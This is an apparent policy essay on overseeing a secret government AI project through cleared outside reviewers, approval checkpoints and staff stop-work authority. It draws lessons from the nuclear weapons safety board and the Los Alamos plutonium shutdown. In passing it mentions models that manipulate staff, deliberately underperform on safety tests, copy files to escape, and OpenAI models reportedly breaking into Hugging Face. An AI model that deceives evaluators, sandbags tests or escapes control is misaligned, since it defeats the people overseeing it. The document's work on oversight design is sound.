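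If the evaluator submitted her sentence to such a review on March 5, she would have an answer by March 12. The reviewer might remove the fact a rival would most want to know, that the model had crossed a danger threshold, and let her say that the project had begun a new phase of training without a safety test its rules required. Reporters could then ask the director why. If he replied that the test was a formality and the model was safe, they could not check, because nobody outside the project could read the logs.

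## Appointing outside reviewers with security clearances

Unlike a reporter, a cleared external reviewer could check the director's claim that the skipped test was a formality. Such a reviewer is an expert outside the project's chain of command who has the clearances needed to inspect the project. A panel on a differing professional opinion hears a single objection after someone files it, whereas outside reviewers can read the logs before anyone complains. The evaluator could also go to them without asking her managers.

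Outside reviewers can be effective only if the project cannot shut them out. Someone other than the managers they inspect must grant their clearances and their access to compartmented information. They need original records, private conversations with staff, and their own engineers to interpret both. Their findings must either bind the project or require a senior official to respond. Someone must also keep their seats filled, because a review body without members cannot use its legal powers.

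Congress created a body much like this in 1988 for the plants that build nuclear weapons. Its record is the best available test of the idea, and the last two years of it are discouraging.

### The board that inspects nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees about 100 facilities at ten Energy Department sites. The department owns the plants, sets their production targets and writes their safety rules, so it has the same mix of duties a government-run AI project would have. In *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced the board's creation to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which lawmakers doubted that the department could judge its own safety.

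The board has five seats. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. Three members make a quorum. The board cannot fine the department or close a plant. Its main tool is a published formal recommendation. The energy secretary may reject it but must answer in writing and report the rejection to Congress. If he accepts it, he must write a plan for carrying it out. The board can also hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and set "reporting requirements", which are demands for a report or briefing by a certain date.

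The staff do most of the work. DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $45 million and 120 employees, about 80 of them technical, with resident inspectors at five sites. Since fiscal year 2023 the board has had a formal programme for safety allegations, many of which come from workers at the plants. One set of allegations led it to investigate the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The investigators found 19 ways to improve how the plant obtains and installs the parts that keep nuclear explosives safe. An AI evaluator could use a programme like this.

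The board's advice alone has sometimes been enough to get a hazard fixed. After one recommendation, the department replaced ceilings at Pantex so that debris would not fall on a nuclear explosive. After the board's staff asked questions, contractors removed brittle cast-iron fittings from the design of a plutonium plant's fire-suppression system before anyone had installed them. These examples come from the board's funding request, so they are presumably its best. But when the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities in South Carolina, the board could do little more than require a yearly progress report.

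### How the seats emptied

The board last had five members in 2017. It first lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, under President Biden, and lost its quorum again in January 2025, when its chair's retirement left two members. According to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025), the acting chair, Thomas Summers, finished his term on October 18, 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member.

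The board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025), but no nomination had reached the Senate by November 2025 (NRC OIG, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025). In August 2026 Lee was still the only member, according to a Seattle Times article quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch (*DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board*, 2026). Nobody appears to have announced an appointment since. Lee's term ends in October 2027.

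GAO explained that the board can offer only non-binding advice after a year without a quorum, a point it reached on January 31, 2026. The secretary never had to follow the board's formal recommendations, but he did have to answer them, and the board can no longer issue them. It also cannot hold hearings. The staff still inspect the plants and can issue reporting requirements, a power Summers delegated to them before leaving. They can find a fault and ask about it, but they can't make the secretary explain in public why he will not fix it.

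Presidents of both parties let this happen, and the appointment rules made it more likely. The two members GAO interviewed had each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee lost nearly two years of hers before she was sworn in. In the defence bill for fiscal year 2020, Congress also barred members from staying past their terms except to preserve a quorum. When Summers's term ended, there was no quorum to preserve, so he had to leave.

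Congress made that change because two outside reviews in 2018 found that the members' relationship was divisive and dysfunctional, and that the staff had lost confidence in them. The staff's engagement score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024, and GAO judged in 2025 that the board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations for better management. The rule was meant to remove quarrelsome members, but those involved in the quarrel had already left by the time it helped to remove nearly all of the board's members.

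### The dispute over access

By law the energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, staff and information it considers necessary. The secretary may deny access to anyone who lacks a suitable clearance or does not need the access for their duties. In 2018 the department tried to narrow the board's access with an order that, ProPublica reported, withheld some sensitive information from the board and required officials to speak to it "with one voice". Congress responded by strengthening the law, and in 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on how access would work. On July 1, 2025, the board told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months (DNFSB 2025).

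In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported no formal refusals but several long periods without a reply. The most serious concerned an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists experiment on nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Leaders of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds warheads, were considering whether to exempt the laboratory from requirements on automatic fire suppression and on protecting people underground, although the NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

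The board's staff tried for five months to discuss the plan. While they waited, the NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption. According to DNFSB (2025), the site has until April 2, 2027, to finish fire modelling that shows its safety controls would work. The evaluator's managers similarly approved the next phase of training and left the test for later. Unlike them, the NNSA attached a deadline and a condition. But the board's advice was most useful before the decision, and the department could avoid receiving it by not replying.

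In July 2026 DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were "the most significant in its history". The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The board could no longer observe certain safety meetings or see the schedule of upcoming experiments in Nevada. When it asked for the technical reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex, the NNSA withheld them as "intended strictly for internal purposes". The board's staff had also been unable to review the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because the NNSA had paused its cooperation while it considered whether the subject was within the board's remit.

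The public also sees less now. The board used to post its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports, but it stopped that summer while it worked with the department to review how sensitive its documents were, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still did not have full access to the Nevada site.

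In a memorandum of March 10, 2026, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of complaint, two senior department officials wrote that the board only advises and that the department remains responsible for the safety and security of its sites. Field offices had complained that some of the board's requests went beyond its legal authority. The officials told the offices not to hand over drafts or records of internal deliberation, to remember that Congress had excluded the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters.

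Some of this is reasonable, since officials may write more frankly if outsiders never see their drafts, and not every building on a nuclear site falls within the board's remit. But the board has the better reading of the law on weapons information and deliberative information. The sentence after the one on atomic weapons gives the board any weapons information it needs for its work. The law also forbids the board to publish deliberative information, which would make little sense if the board could not receive any. However, the board has no practical way to enforce its reading, and it had been waiting for a reply from the department's lawyers since March.

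The empty seats made the dispute worse, because some department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason for not responding. But the board had at least four members in 2018, when the department first tried to restrict it, so the vacancies were not the only cause, and a full board would not guarantee access.

Access for reviewers also would not guarantee that anyone acts on their warnings. SRS Watch reported that a fire released radioactive material at the Savannah River National Laboratory on October 28, 2026, and that the board had already warned the department about fire suppression there.

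### Other reviewers who can see secrets

Three other bodies show different ways of choosing cleared outsiders.

| Reviewers | Who chooses them | What they do | Who can sideline them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The court's judges | Give a second view in secret cases, in which the government is usually the only party | The judges, who decide when to call on them |
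| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president and the Senate | Examine counterterrorism programmes and publish reports | The president |
| JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists | Its existing members | Study technical questions for government agencies | The agencies, which decide what to ask and whether to pay |

Under a 2015 law, judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court choose outside advocates, who receive security clearances. This is evidence that the government can clear people whom the agencies under review did not select, because the judges have no surveillance programme to defend. But the advocates can't open a case themselves, so they would be a poor model for finding a danger that no one has yet reported.

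The privacy board can choose its own subjects, but it took up the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records only after Edward Snowden's leak. After reading the secret record, the board's cleared outsiders publicly concluded in January 2014 that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis, and Congress ended it the following year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. A judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The nuclear board lost its quorum that same month because nobody replaced a member who retired. A president can therefore disable a board of this kind by dismissing members or by leaving vacancies unfilled.

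JASON has advised the government since 1960, and many of its members hold high clearances. They insist on choosing their own colleagues, and in 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit DARPA's picks. Another Pentagon office took over the funding. When the Defense Department ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to fund the group. JASON survived because it had several possible customers. A single AI project might be its reviewers' only customer, so they would need money directly from Congress.

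### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a civilian board of technical experts, with appointments modelled on the nuclear board's but with much more power. An act of Congress would let it approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Its members would have the same access to data centres, records and people as the contractors working there. They would rule on technical safety and leave strategy, such as whether to negotiate with a rival country, to the rest of the government.

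Requiring the AI project to get its board's approval at each checkpoint would fix one of the nuclear board's weaknesses, which was that the NNSA gained time by ignoring the board's staff. The AI project's managers would have a reason to answer their board's questions quickly, because ignoring them would delay the project.

But the proposal uses the same appointment procedure that has failed to keep seats filled on the nuclear board, which was already down to two members when the study appeared in September 2025. Vacancies would also have a greater effect on the new board, because Hastings-Woodhouse suggested requiring a supermajority for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deploying a newly trained model inside the project. If that meant two-thirds of five seats, these decisions would need four votes, and a board with three members could approve none of them. To avoid this, a president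 might fill the seats promptly, fill them with loyalists or ask Congress to abolish the board.

Safety would be hard to separate from strategy, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged. A board that knows a rival is close behind may accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. It would help if the board wrote down its estimate of the danger before anyone briefed it on the rival's progress.

### Evaluators inside the companies

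The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that it would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

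Resident inspectors at nuclear plants do a job similar to that of outside reviewers. Someone who works in the building notices a cancelled test or a worried engineer that a visiting committee would probably miss. But inspectors can grow too close to the people they see every day, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long they may stay at one site.

A government-run project would also weaken the arrangement because the government evaluators, who are outsiders at a private company, might work for the same department as the project's managers. The draft's evaluators would keep some independence if they stayed in the Commerce Department while the Defense Department ran the project, although both departments answer to the president. A bill written for such projects would let the evaluators enter them and require that their reports also go to Congress.

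### Independent assessors for the classified tests

The federation's page also includes a proposal for the Defense Department to assign the NSA's classified testing under Executive Order 14409 to federally funded research and development centres. These nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government. They would run the tests in secure facilities, keep complete logs and report whether a model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it or gave an inconclusive result. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

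FAS suggested budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. These centres already have cleared staff and secure computers, so they could start much sooner than a new agency. Allowing an "undetermined" result is also sensible, because it lets assessors answer honestly when a software fault might explain what they see, as in the evaluator's case.

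The centres' sponsoring agreements largely bar them from taking AI companies' money, so they would be independent of those companies. They would still depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors them and must be able to see what they do. That is a minor problem when the department is judging a private company's model, but a serious one if the department owns the model. The centres could still do the work if Congress paid for it separately and their reports went to an outside board as well as to the department. Their assessments would need to cover deception as well as hacking.

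### Clearances and records that the project does not control

If a project issues its reviewers' clearances, it can remove a critic by revoking her clearance instead of dismissing her, and the courts would be unlikely to intervene. An agency with no part in the project should therefore grant and revoke the clearances. If the project's security office suspected a reviewer of spying, it could ask that agency to suspend her at once, and a deputy who already had access would replace her the same day. This arrangement would not weaken security, and the project would gain nothing by inventing a suspicion because the deputy would continue the review.

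The law should also put the reviewers and their staff on every compartment's access list. The nuclear board's experience suggests that a general right to information is too weak alone, because the department can delay each request while it debates whether the right applies. Reviewers should have standing accounts that let them read test results and training logs without asking. In February 2026 the NNSA cut off the board's staff from databases on the Nevada site without telling them. An AI project should be able to close a reviewer's account only if the director orders it in writing and sends Congress a copy the same day.

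Access to the project would make outside reviewers attractive targets for foreign spies. But they do not need copies of the model's weights, and they could read the most sensitive logs on computers inside the project's buildings.

### Advice or veto

One argument for limiting reviewers to advice is that an elected government should decide how much danger to accept. Another is that it is easier to hold one director responsible for a bad decision than a director and a board who can blame each other. Reviewers who can only approve or refuse may also become too cautious, since people will remember a disaster they allowed but not the useful work they delayed. The underground laboratory supports giving reviewers a veto, because the department went ahead there before it had heard the advice.

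In a workable position between the two, the director would keep the final decision, but an approval would take effect only after the reviewers had confirmed that they had the records they asked for, given a written opinion and received a signed answer. A deadline of five working days from receipt of the records would keep the reviewers from stalling. They could have a full veto over a few steps that are hard to undo, such as letting a new model do research inside the project with little supervision. The president could override the veto, but only personally and in writing.

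Suppose the evaluator takes her result to a resident reviewer on Wednesday, March 3, 2027. If the reviewers had a full quorum but only the nuclear board's powers, they could send a formal recommendation. The energy secretary has 45 days after publication to answer the board's recommendations, so with an equivalent deadline the project could wait until mid-April to reply, six weeks into the larger training run. Under the intermediate rule, the reviewer would read the logs on Wednesday and ask for the follow-up test. Thursday's approval would not take effect until the project supplied the test result or an explanation, signed by the director, of why there was none.

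### Who appoints, and what happens when seats are empty

Giving the reviewers more power leaves Congress less say in choosing them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not appoint officials who enforce federal law, so the president would almost certainly have to appoint the members of a board with a veto. If the board only advises, the leaders of both parties in Congress could each name some of its members, and a president who disliked the board could not leave it empty by declining to nominate anyone. This is an argument for limiting the board to advice, or to the intermediate rule if the courts would accept it.

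For a board with a veto, Congress could at least make it harder to delay appointments. The National Academy of Sciences already keeps a list of qualified people for the nuclear board, and a statute could require the president to nominate someone from such a list within 60 days. Terms should begin when a member takes office. Members whose terms expire should stay until a successor arrives, for up to two years. This rule would have kept Summers in his seat.

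The statute must also state what happens if the board still loses its quorum. If the project may then proceed without approval, a president can remove the check by leaving seats empty. If the project must stop, a hostile Senate can halt it by refusing to confirm anyone, perhaps during an emergency. A better rule would have the Senate confirm three deputies along with the original five members, so a replacement is ready when someone leaves. If the deputies ran out, the board's senior technical officer could exercise its powers for six months, after which no new phase of training could begin. That would give both the president and the Senate a reason to act before the deadline.

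### Finding experts without ties to the developers

Nuclear safety is an old profession with recognised qualifications, while expertise in the dangers of advanced AI is newer and much of it belongs to people who work or have worked for the developers. Prominence in machine learning does not guarantee that expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts used in research on catastrophic risk. Respondents who knew the concepts tended to see the risks differently, so the choice of experts can determine the outcome of a review.

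Hastings-Woodhouse suggested recruiting reviewers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and from offices that test military technology. These groups are small and have some ties to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate models, and a reviewer who hopes for more such work may hesitate to offend them.

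A ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI developer would exclude many of the people who know how training runs go wrong. The nuclear board has no such ban. Many of its engineers came from the Navy's reactors, the weapons plants or the civilian nuclear industry, and Lee spent two decades in leadership roles at a laboratory on one of the sites the board inspects. A continuing financial interest is more worrying than past employment. Reviewers should sell any shares in AI developers before they start. Private shares are often hard to sell, so reviewers who still hold them should stay out of decisions that affect those companies. Reviewers should also agree not to work for the project or its contractors for two years after they leave, and the government would have to pay them well enough to make that acceptable.

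Full-time reviewers will not know everything, so they should keep their own roster of cleared part-time specialists, like the one suggested for dissent panels. University researchers could serve for a few weeks a year, as members of JASON do. The roster could have included the specialist at another laboratory whom the evaluator wanted to consult on Tuesday evening, provided her employer was not competing for the project's contracts. She could then have looked at the logs on Wednesday morning and said whether she had seen that software fault before.

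## Giving staff the power to halt work

If the specialist had read the logs and called the result real, the evaluator would have gained an ally, but her managers could still have gone ahead with the training run. To prevent that, the project would have to give its staff stop-work authority, the recognised power to halt, without punishment, an activity they believe to be dangerous.

### Refusing, stopping and withholding approval

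American workers already have a right to refuse dangerous tasks, which the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). That right is much narrower than a power to stop the tasks. At an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, maintenance staff had to clear fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Several workers had fallen partly through it, and on June 28, 1974, one fell to his death. Two colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to their managers and then contacted the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The next night their foreman told them to work on an old section of the screen. When they refused, the company sent them home without six hours' pay and reprimanded them in writing.

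The justices unanimously upheld the Labor Department regulation that protected the two men. The regulation covers a worker who reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no time to get the hazard fixed through official channels and, where possible, has already asked the employer to fix it. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* also lists the condition that the worker had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment. The regulation does not require the employer to pay for the missed hours or repair the hazard. Congress rejected a proposal to let the Labor Department shut down part of a plant in an emergency, so the department has to ask a court to order it.

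This right would do little for an AI evaluator. She is in no physical danger at her desk, and if she refused to work, training would continue with one fewer person checking it. The Energy Department's Part 708 also protects laboratory staff who refuse work that endangers the public, but it still lets them stop only their own work.

Stop-work authority is stronger than a right to refuse one's own work because it binds other people, who must stop working when a colleague tells them to. If a board must approve an activity before it begins, nobody has to notice a danger in time or find the courage to interrupt. But a board decides at planned stages, and a model can become dangerous between them, so an AI project needs both board approval and staff who can stop work.

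### Rules at weapons sites, oil platforms and car factories

At Energy Department sites, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), known as Part 851, gives contractors' employees the right to stop work when they discover employees exposed to imminent danger or other serious hazards. They must use this right in a "justifiable and responsible manner", and a manager could dispute whether a stoppage met that standard. The energy secretary can also order a contractor to stop. The contractor has 15 days to ask for a change, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the secretary suspends it.

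Part 851 has two gaps that an AI project should not copy. Its stop-work right covers harm to workers, but an AI system may endanger people far from the site. Part 851 also excludes radiological hazards and work on nuclear explosives to the extent that other rules regulate them, so the right is least certain for the work that could cause the worst accidents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) would loosen Part 851 for some reactor contractors, but the changes it describes would not affect the right to stop work.

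The offshore rules in the Code of Federal Regulations are a better model. They date from 2013, three years after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers. Everyone on a platform, including contractors, has the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops safely and in an orderly way. One named person with "ultimate work authority" decides when the danger has passed and must record the decision to restart in writing.

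Toyota gives a similar power to its assembly workers, mainly to protect the quality of its cars. As Hastings-Woodhouse described it, anyone on the production line can pull a cord, called an Andon cable, if they suspect a problem. A pull first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Many pulls therefore don't delay production, and workers can use the cord without feeling that they have caused a crisis.

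### Why workers hold back

A company can grant this power without anyone ever using it. IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* describes a safety manager who had introduced stop-work authority at a construction company about ten years earlier and could not recall a single halt. The bystander effect may be one reason, since each member of a group may leave it to someone else to act. Workers may also expect punishment. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they stopped a job. For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in western Canada and found that the schemes worked differently in practice from how companies described them.

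The count also depends on what people consider a halt. Researchers who followed operators at a water utility often saw them stop work, but the operators did not consider these stops significant. Most of the stops would probably not have appeared in formal records.

This evidence is thin, and it comes from workplaces where people can often see a loose scaffold or smell gas. People are less likely to stop a job when they are unsure it is dangerous, and an AI evaluator will usually be unsure. An AI project is therefore more likely to have too few halts than too many. It should make the first halt as brief and routine as pulling the cord on a Toyota assembly line.

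### The plutonium facility that stopped in 2013

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, years passed between the first warnings and the halt. Its Plutonium Facility, PF-4, was the only place in the United States that made and tested the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. Too much plutonium in one place can go "critical", starting an uncontrolled chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation. Such accidents have killed 21 people worldwide, three of them at Los Alamos. The laboratory's criticality-safety engineers work out how much plutonium technicians can safely handle and how far apart they must keep it.

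In 2005 the laboratory's criticality-safety programme fell short of many industry standards, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). "We couldn't prove we were safe," said Doug Bowen, one of the engineers. The next year the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board concluded that the laboratory, which had ten criticality-safety engineers, needed more than three times as many. A laboratory manager replied that an accidental chain reaction was not "credible". In September 2007 the laboratory closed PF-4 for a month, after the board's inspectors found more plutonium in the vaults than the inventories listed. The laboratory promised a new internal committee to fix the problems, but in 2010 the Energy Department could find no record that the committee had met.

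On August 11, 2011, technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, exceeding the limit for that workspace by about 25 percent. A few more rods nearby could have started a chain reaction. A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the rods and told a technician to move them apart. The safety rules required everyone to leave instead, because a human body reflects neutrons back into the plutonium and makes a chain reaction more likely. A more senior official let other people in the room keep working.

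Many of the criticality-safety engineers were already frustrated with their managers. Within about a year and a half of the incident, 12 of the 14 had left. An expert group that advises the Energy Department reported in April 2012 that the engineers had lost trust in their line management, but plutonium work continued for another 14 months.

In mid-2013, four federal safety experts went to Neile Miller, the acting head of the NNSA in Washington, and told her that Los Alamos did not have enough people who knew how to prevent a chain reaction. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), she telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. McMillan was reluctant at first because he had thought he could fix the problems while work went on, but he came to accept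 her view and ordered work to stop on June 27.

Official accounts from the time do not mention the telephone call. Davis and Verhaagen (2013), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, attributed the pause to recent assessments and to problems reviewers had found in the facility's procedures. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) cited "shared laboratory and federal concerns". These accounts are compatible with Miller's. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, the laboratory had recorded 15 breaches of its criticality rules in the first half of the year, as many as in all of 2012. It had also already paused work in one room.

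McMillan assured staff that a pause of less than a year would not significantly affect the laboratory's output. The pause lasted more than three years, and people still disagree about when it ended. Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL* reported that the NNSA had announced the facility's return to full operations, but also that 18 more readiness reviews and similar activities remained. *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 30, 2016* (Verhaagen and Plaue, 2016) recorded that the laboratory had completed a "revised" version of its restart project. In June 2017 the government had still not allowed some work with plutonium liquids to resume, and the Center for Public Integrity described the shutdown as nearly four years long.

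An internal estimate from 2013 put the lost productivity from the halt at up to $1.36 million a day, and the laboratory missed 29 planned tests of warhead cores. Nobody can know whether the halt prevented a fatal accident. Managers probably made it longer by not stopping work in August 2011, when most of the people who could have fixed the problems were still there. By June 2013 Los Alamos had only one qualified criticality-safety engineer left, a junior one, and had to borrow engineers from other sites and bring back retirees. That December, the NNSA told the DNFSB that the workload of such staff generally limited the pace of the restart.

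### A first halt that any technical worker can order

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that even junior technical staff in a centralised AI project should be able to stop a training run immediately, with longer halts requiring approval from increasingly senior people.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Any member of the technical staff | She contacts a duty officer, who stops the training run |
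| Within the hour | The person who asked for the halt | She sends a written justification to the project's internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams |
| Within several more hours | Those teams | If they find the threat credible, they take it to the board and a designated senior official |
| After that | The board | It decides whether to resume training or extend the halt |

The duty officer would be the only intermediary. Senior staff would take turns in the post and stay away from the model while they held it, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The president could order a halt through the same officer. The study assumes that the data centre has no connection to outside networks, so a remote switch would not work.

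The proposal needs three additions. The duty officer should be required to grant the first halt, since otherwise the worker can only ask for one. At least two officers should be on duty in case one is asleep or ill. The rules should also state that if the hour ends without a decision, the run stays stopped until a named person signs one, which gives the project a strong reason to answer quickly. If training resumed automatically, managers could defeat a warning by not answering it, as the NNSA did when it left the nuclear safety board's staff waiting for five months.

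Engineers must also work out in advance how to stop safely. At one nuclear site, an operator who saw a liquid going critical switched off the stirrer, which made the problem worse. Stopping a training run is technically simple, but a careless halt could destroy the logs needed to explain the alarm. The procedure should require the duty officer to save a copy of the model and its records, cut off the model's access to other systems, and change nothing else.

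The study would also give the board four or more checkpoints, stages that the project may not pass until the board approves:

1. before the main training of a new model begins;
2. after that training, before the project refines the model for particular uses;
3. before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
4. whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

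Before each new step, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to proceed. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the Columbia engineers had to prove that the shuttle's wing was unsafe.

The standard would be demanding. The study cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI model much more capable than today's, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly in it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepted that a project that kept to this standard would probably have to pause until the science improved. A government that fears a rival may not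 accept a pause. The board would then be tempted to approve weak safety cases, so it should record openly, at least inside the project, when it is accepting a risk that it cannot measure.

### Sabotage, and requests instead of halts

Managers of a secret project would worry that a foreign agent could call halts to slow it down. An employee who thinks the project is a mistake could also do this, by calling a halt each time it makes progress. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged this risk and described an alternative in which staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review the request within a short time.

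A request made on a false alarm loses no training time, because training continues during the review. But the model also keeps acting, and how much this matters depends on how fast a danger can develop, which researchers dispute. Some think an AI system could improve itself from ordinary to overwhelming ability within hours or even minutes. That remains speculative, but a model does not have to be superhuman to copy files to another computer within half an hour.

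Keeping the first halt short weakens the objection that a saboteur could abuse the power. A saboteur who stopped training for an hour every day would make the project lose about 4 percent of its training time, and security staff would know the saboteur's name from the first day. A spy with access to the model could do far more damage by quietly stealing its weights. If reviewers reject a halt, the project could also require a second person's agreement before anyone calls another on the same grounds, but it should not take the power away from anyone merely for having been wrong.

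As a compromise, staff whose concerns are serious but not immediate could request a halt. The duty officer would then stop the run unless reviewers established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for automated alerts in August 2026. Staff who see signs of an escape or an attack in progress should still be able to stop the run first and explain afterwards.

### What false alarms would cost

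If everyone can halt work, the time lost to false alarms depends on how often people are wrong and how long each halt lasts. Suppose a project has 300 technical staff, and each has a 1 percent chance in any month of halting work over a false alarm. The project should expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 false alarms a month. If each stops all training for an hour, the project loses 3 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, or about 0.4 percent. If each stops all training for a day, the project loses 3 of the 30 days, or 10 percent.

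Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how likely the staff are to catch a real danger, and on what it would cost to miss one. Both costs can be measured in lost time:

break-even chance per month = (false alarms per month × hours per halt) ÷ hours lost if the project misses a real danger

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, or 336 hours, in the summer of 2026. If missing a danger would set a project back by that much, three hour-long halts a month would save more time than they lose, on average, when the monthly chance of catching a real danger is above 3 ÷ 336, or 0.9 percent. That is about one real danger every nine years. If each halt lasts a day, the threshold rises to 21 percent, or about one every five months. If missing a danger would set the project back a year, both thresholds would be much lower.

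| Staff | Monthly chance of a false alarm, per person | Length of each halt | False alarms a month | Training time lost | Break-even monthly chance if a missed danger costs two weeks | If it costs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 hour | 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% | 1 day | 3 | 10% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1 hour, but 1 in 10 lasts a day | 3 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
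| 300 | 5% | 1 hour | 15 | 2.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 1 day | 0.3 | 1% | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 hour | 10 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 0.1% |

The figures are invented, and several factors would change the result. If a halt prevents the harm only half the time, the break-even chance doubles. If it stops only one of ten equal training runs, the time lost falls to a tenth. Restarting a large run may take longer than the halt, in which case short halts would delay the project more than their length suggests. But the calculation counts only the project's own time. It leaves out harm to people outside the project, and preventing that harm is the main reason to give staff this power.

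The 1 percent figure is probably too high. It implies 36 false alarms a year from 300 people, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with a much larger staff, receives about ten formal objections a year.

In the row where one halt in ten lasts a day, these long halts account for almost three-quarters of the lost time. A project that wants to save time should therefore pay for reviewers who can resolve an alarm at any hour, without changing the number of people who can raise one. However, if a real danger came once in five years, the reviewers would see about 180 false alarms for each real one and might start to treat every alarm as routine, as the space shuttle's managers did with falling foam.

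### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI provides the closest recent example of a halt in frontier AI. On August 18, 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on the latest models intended for release. The company also paused its largest frontier run. Its new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for whatever it covers, far more than the 0.4 percent in the example of hour-long halts.

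OpenAI's managers made that decision about their own company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject the recommendations, with a board committee overseeing them. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic also judged for itself whether it needed to stop, telling Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

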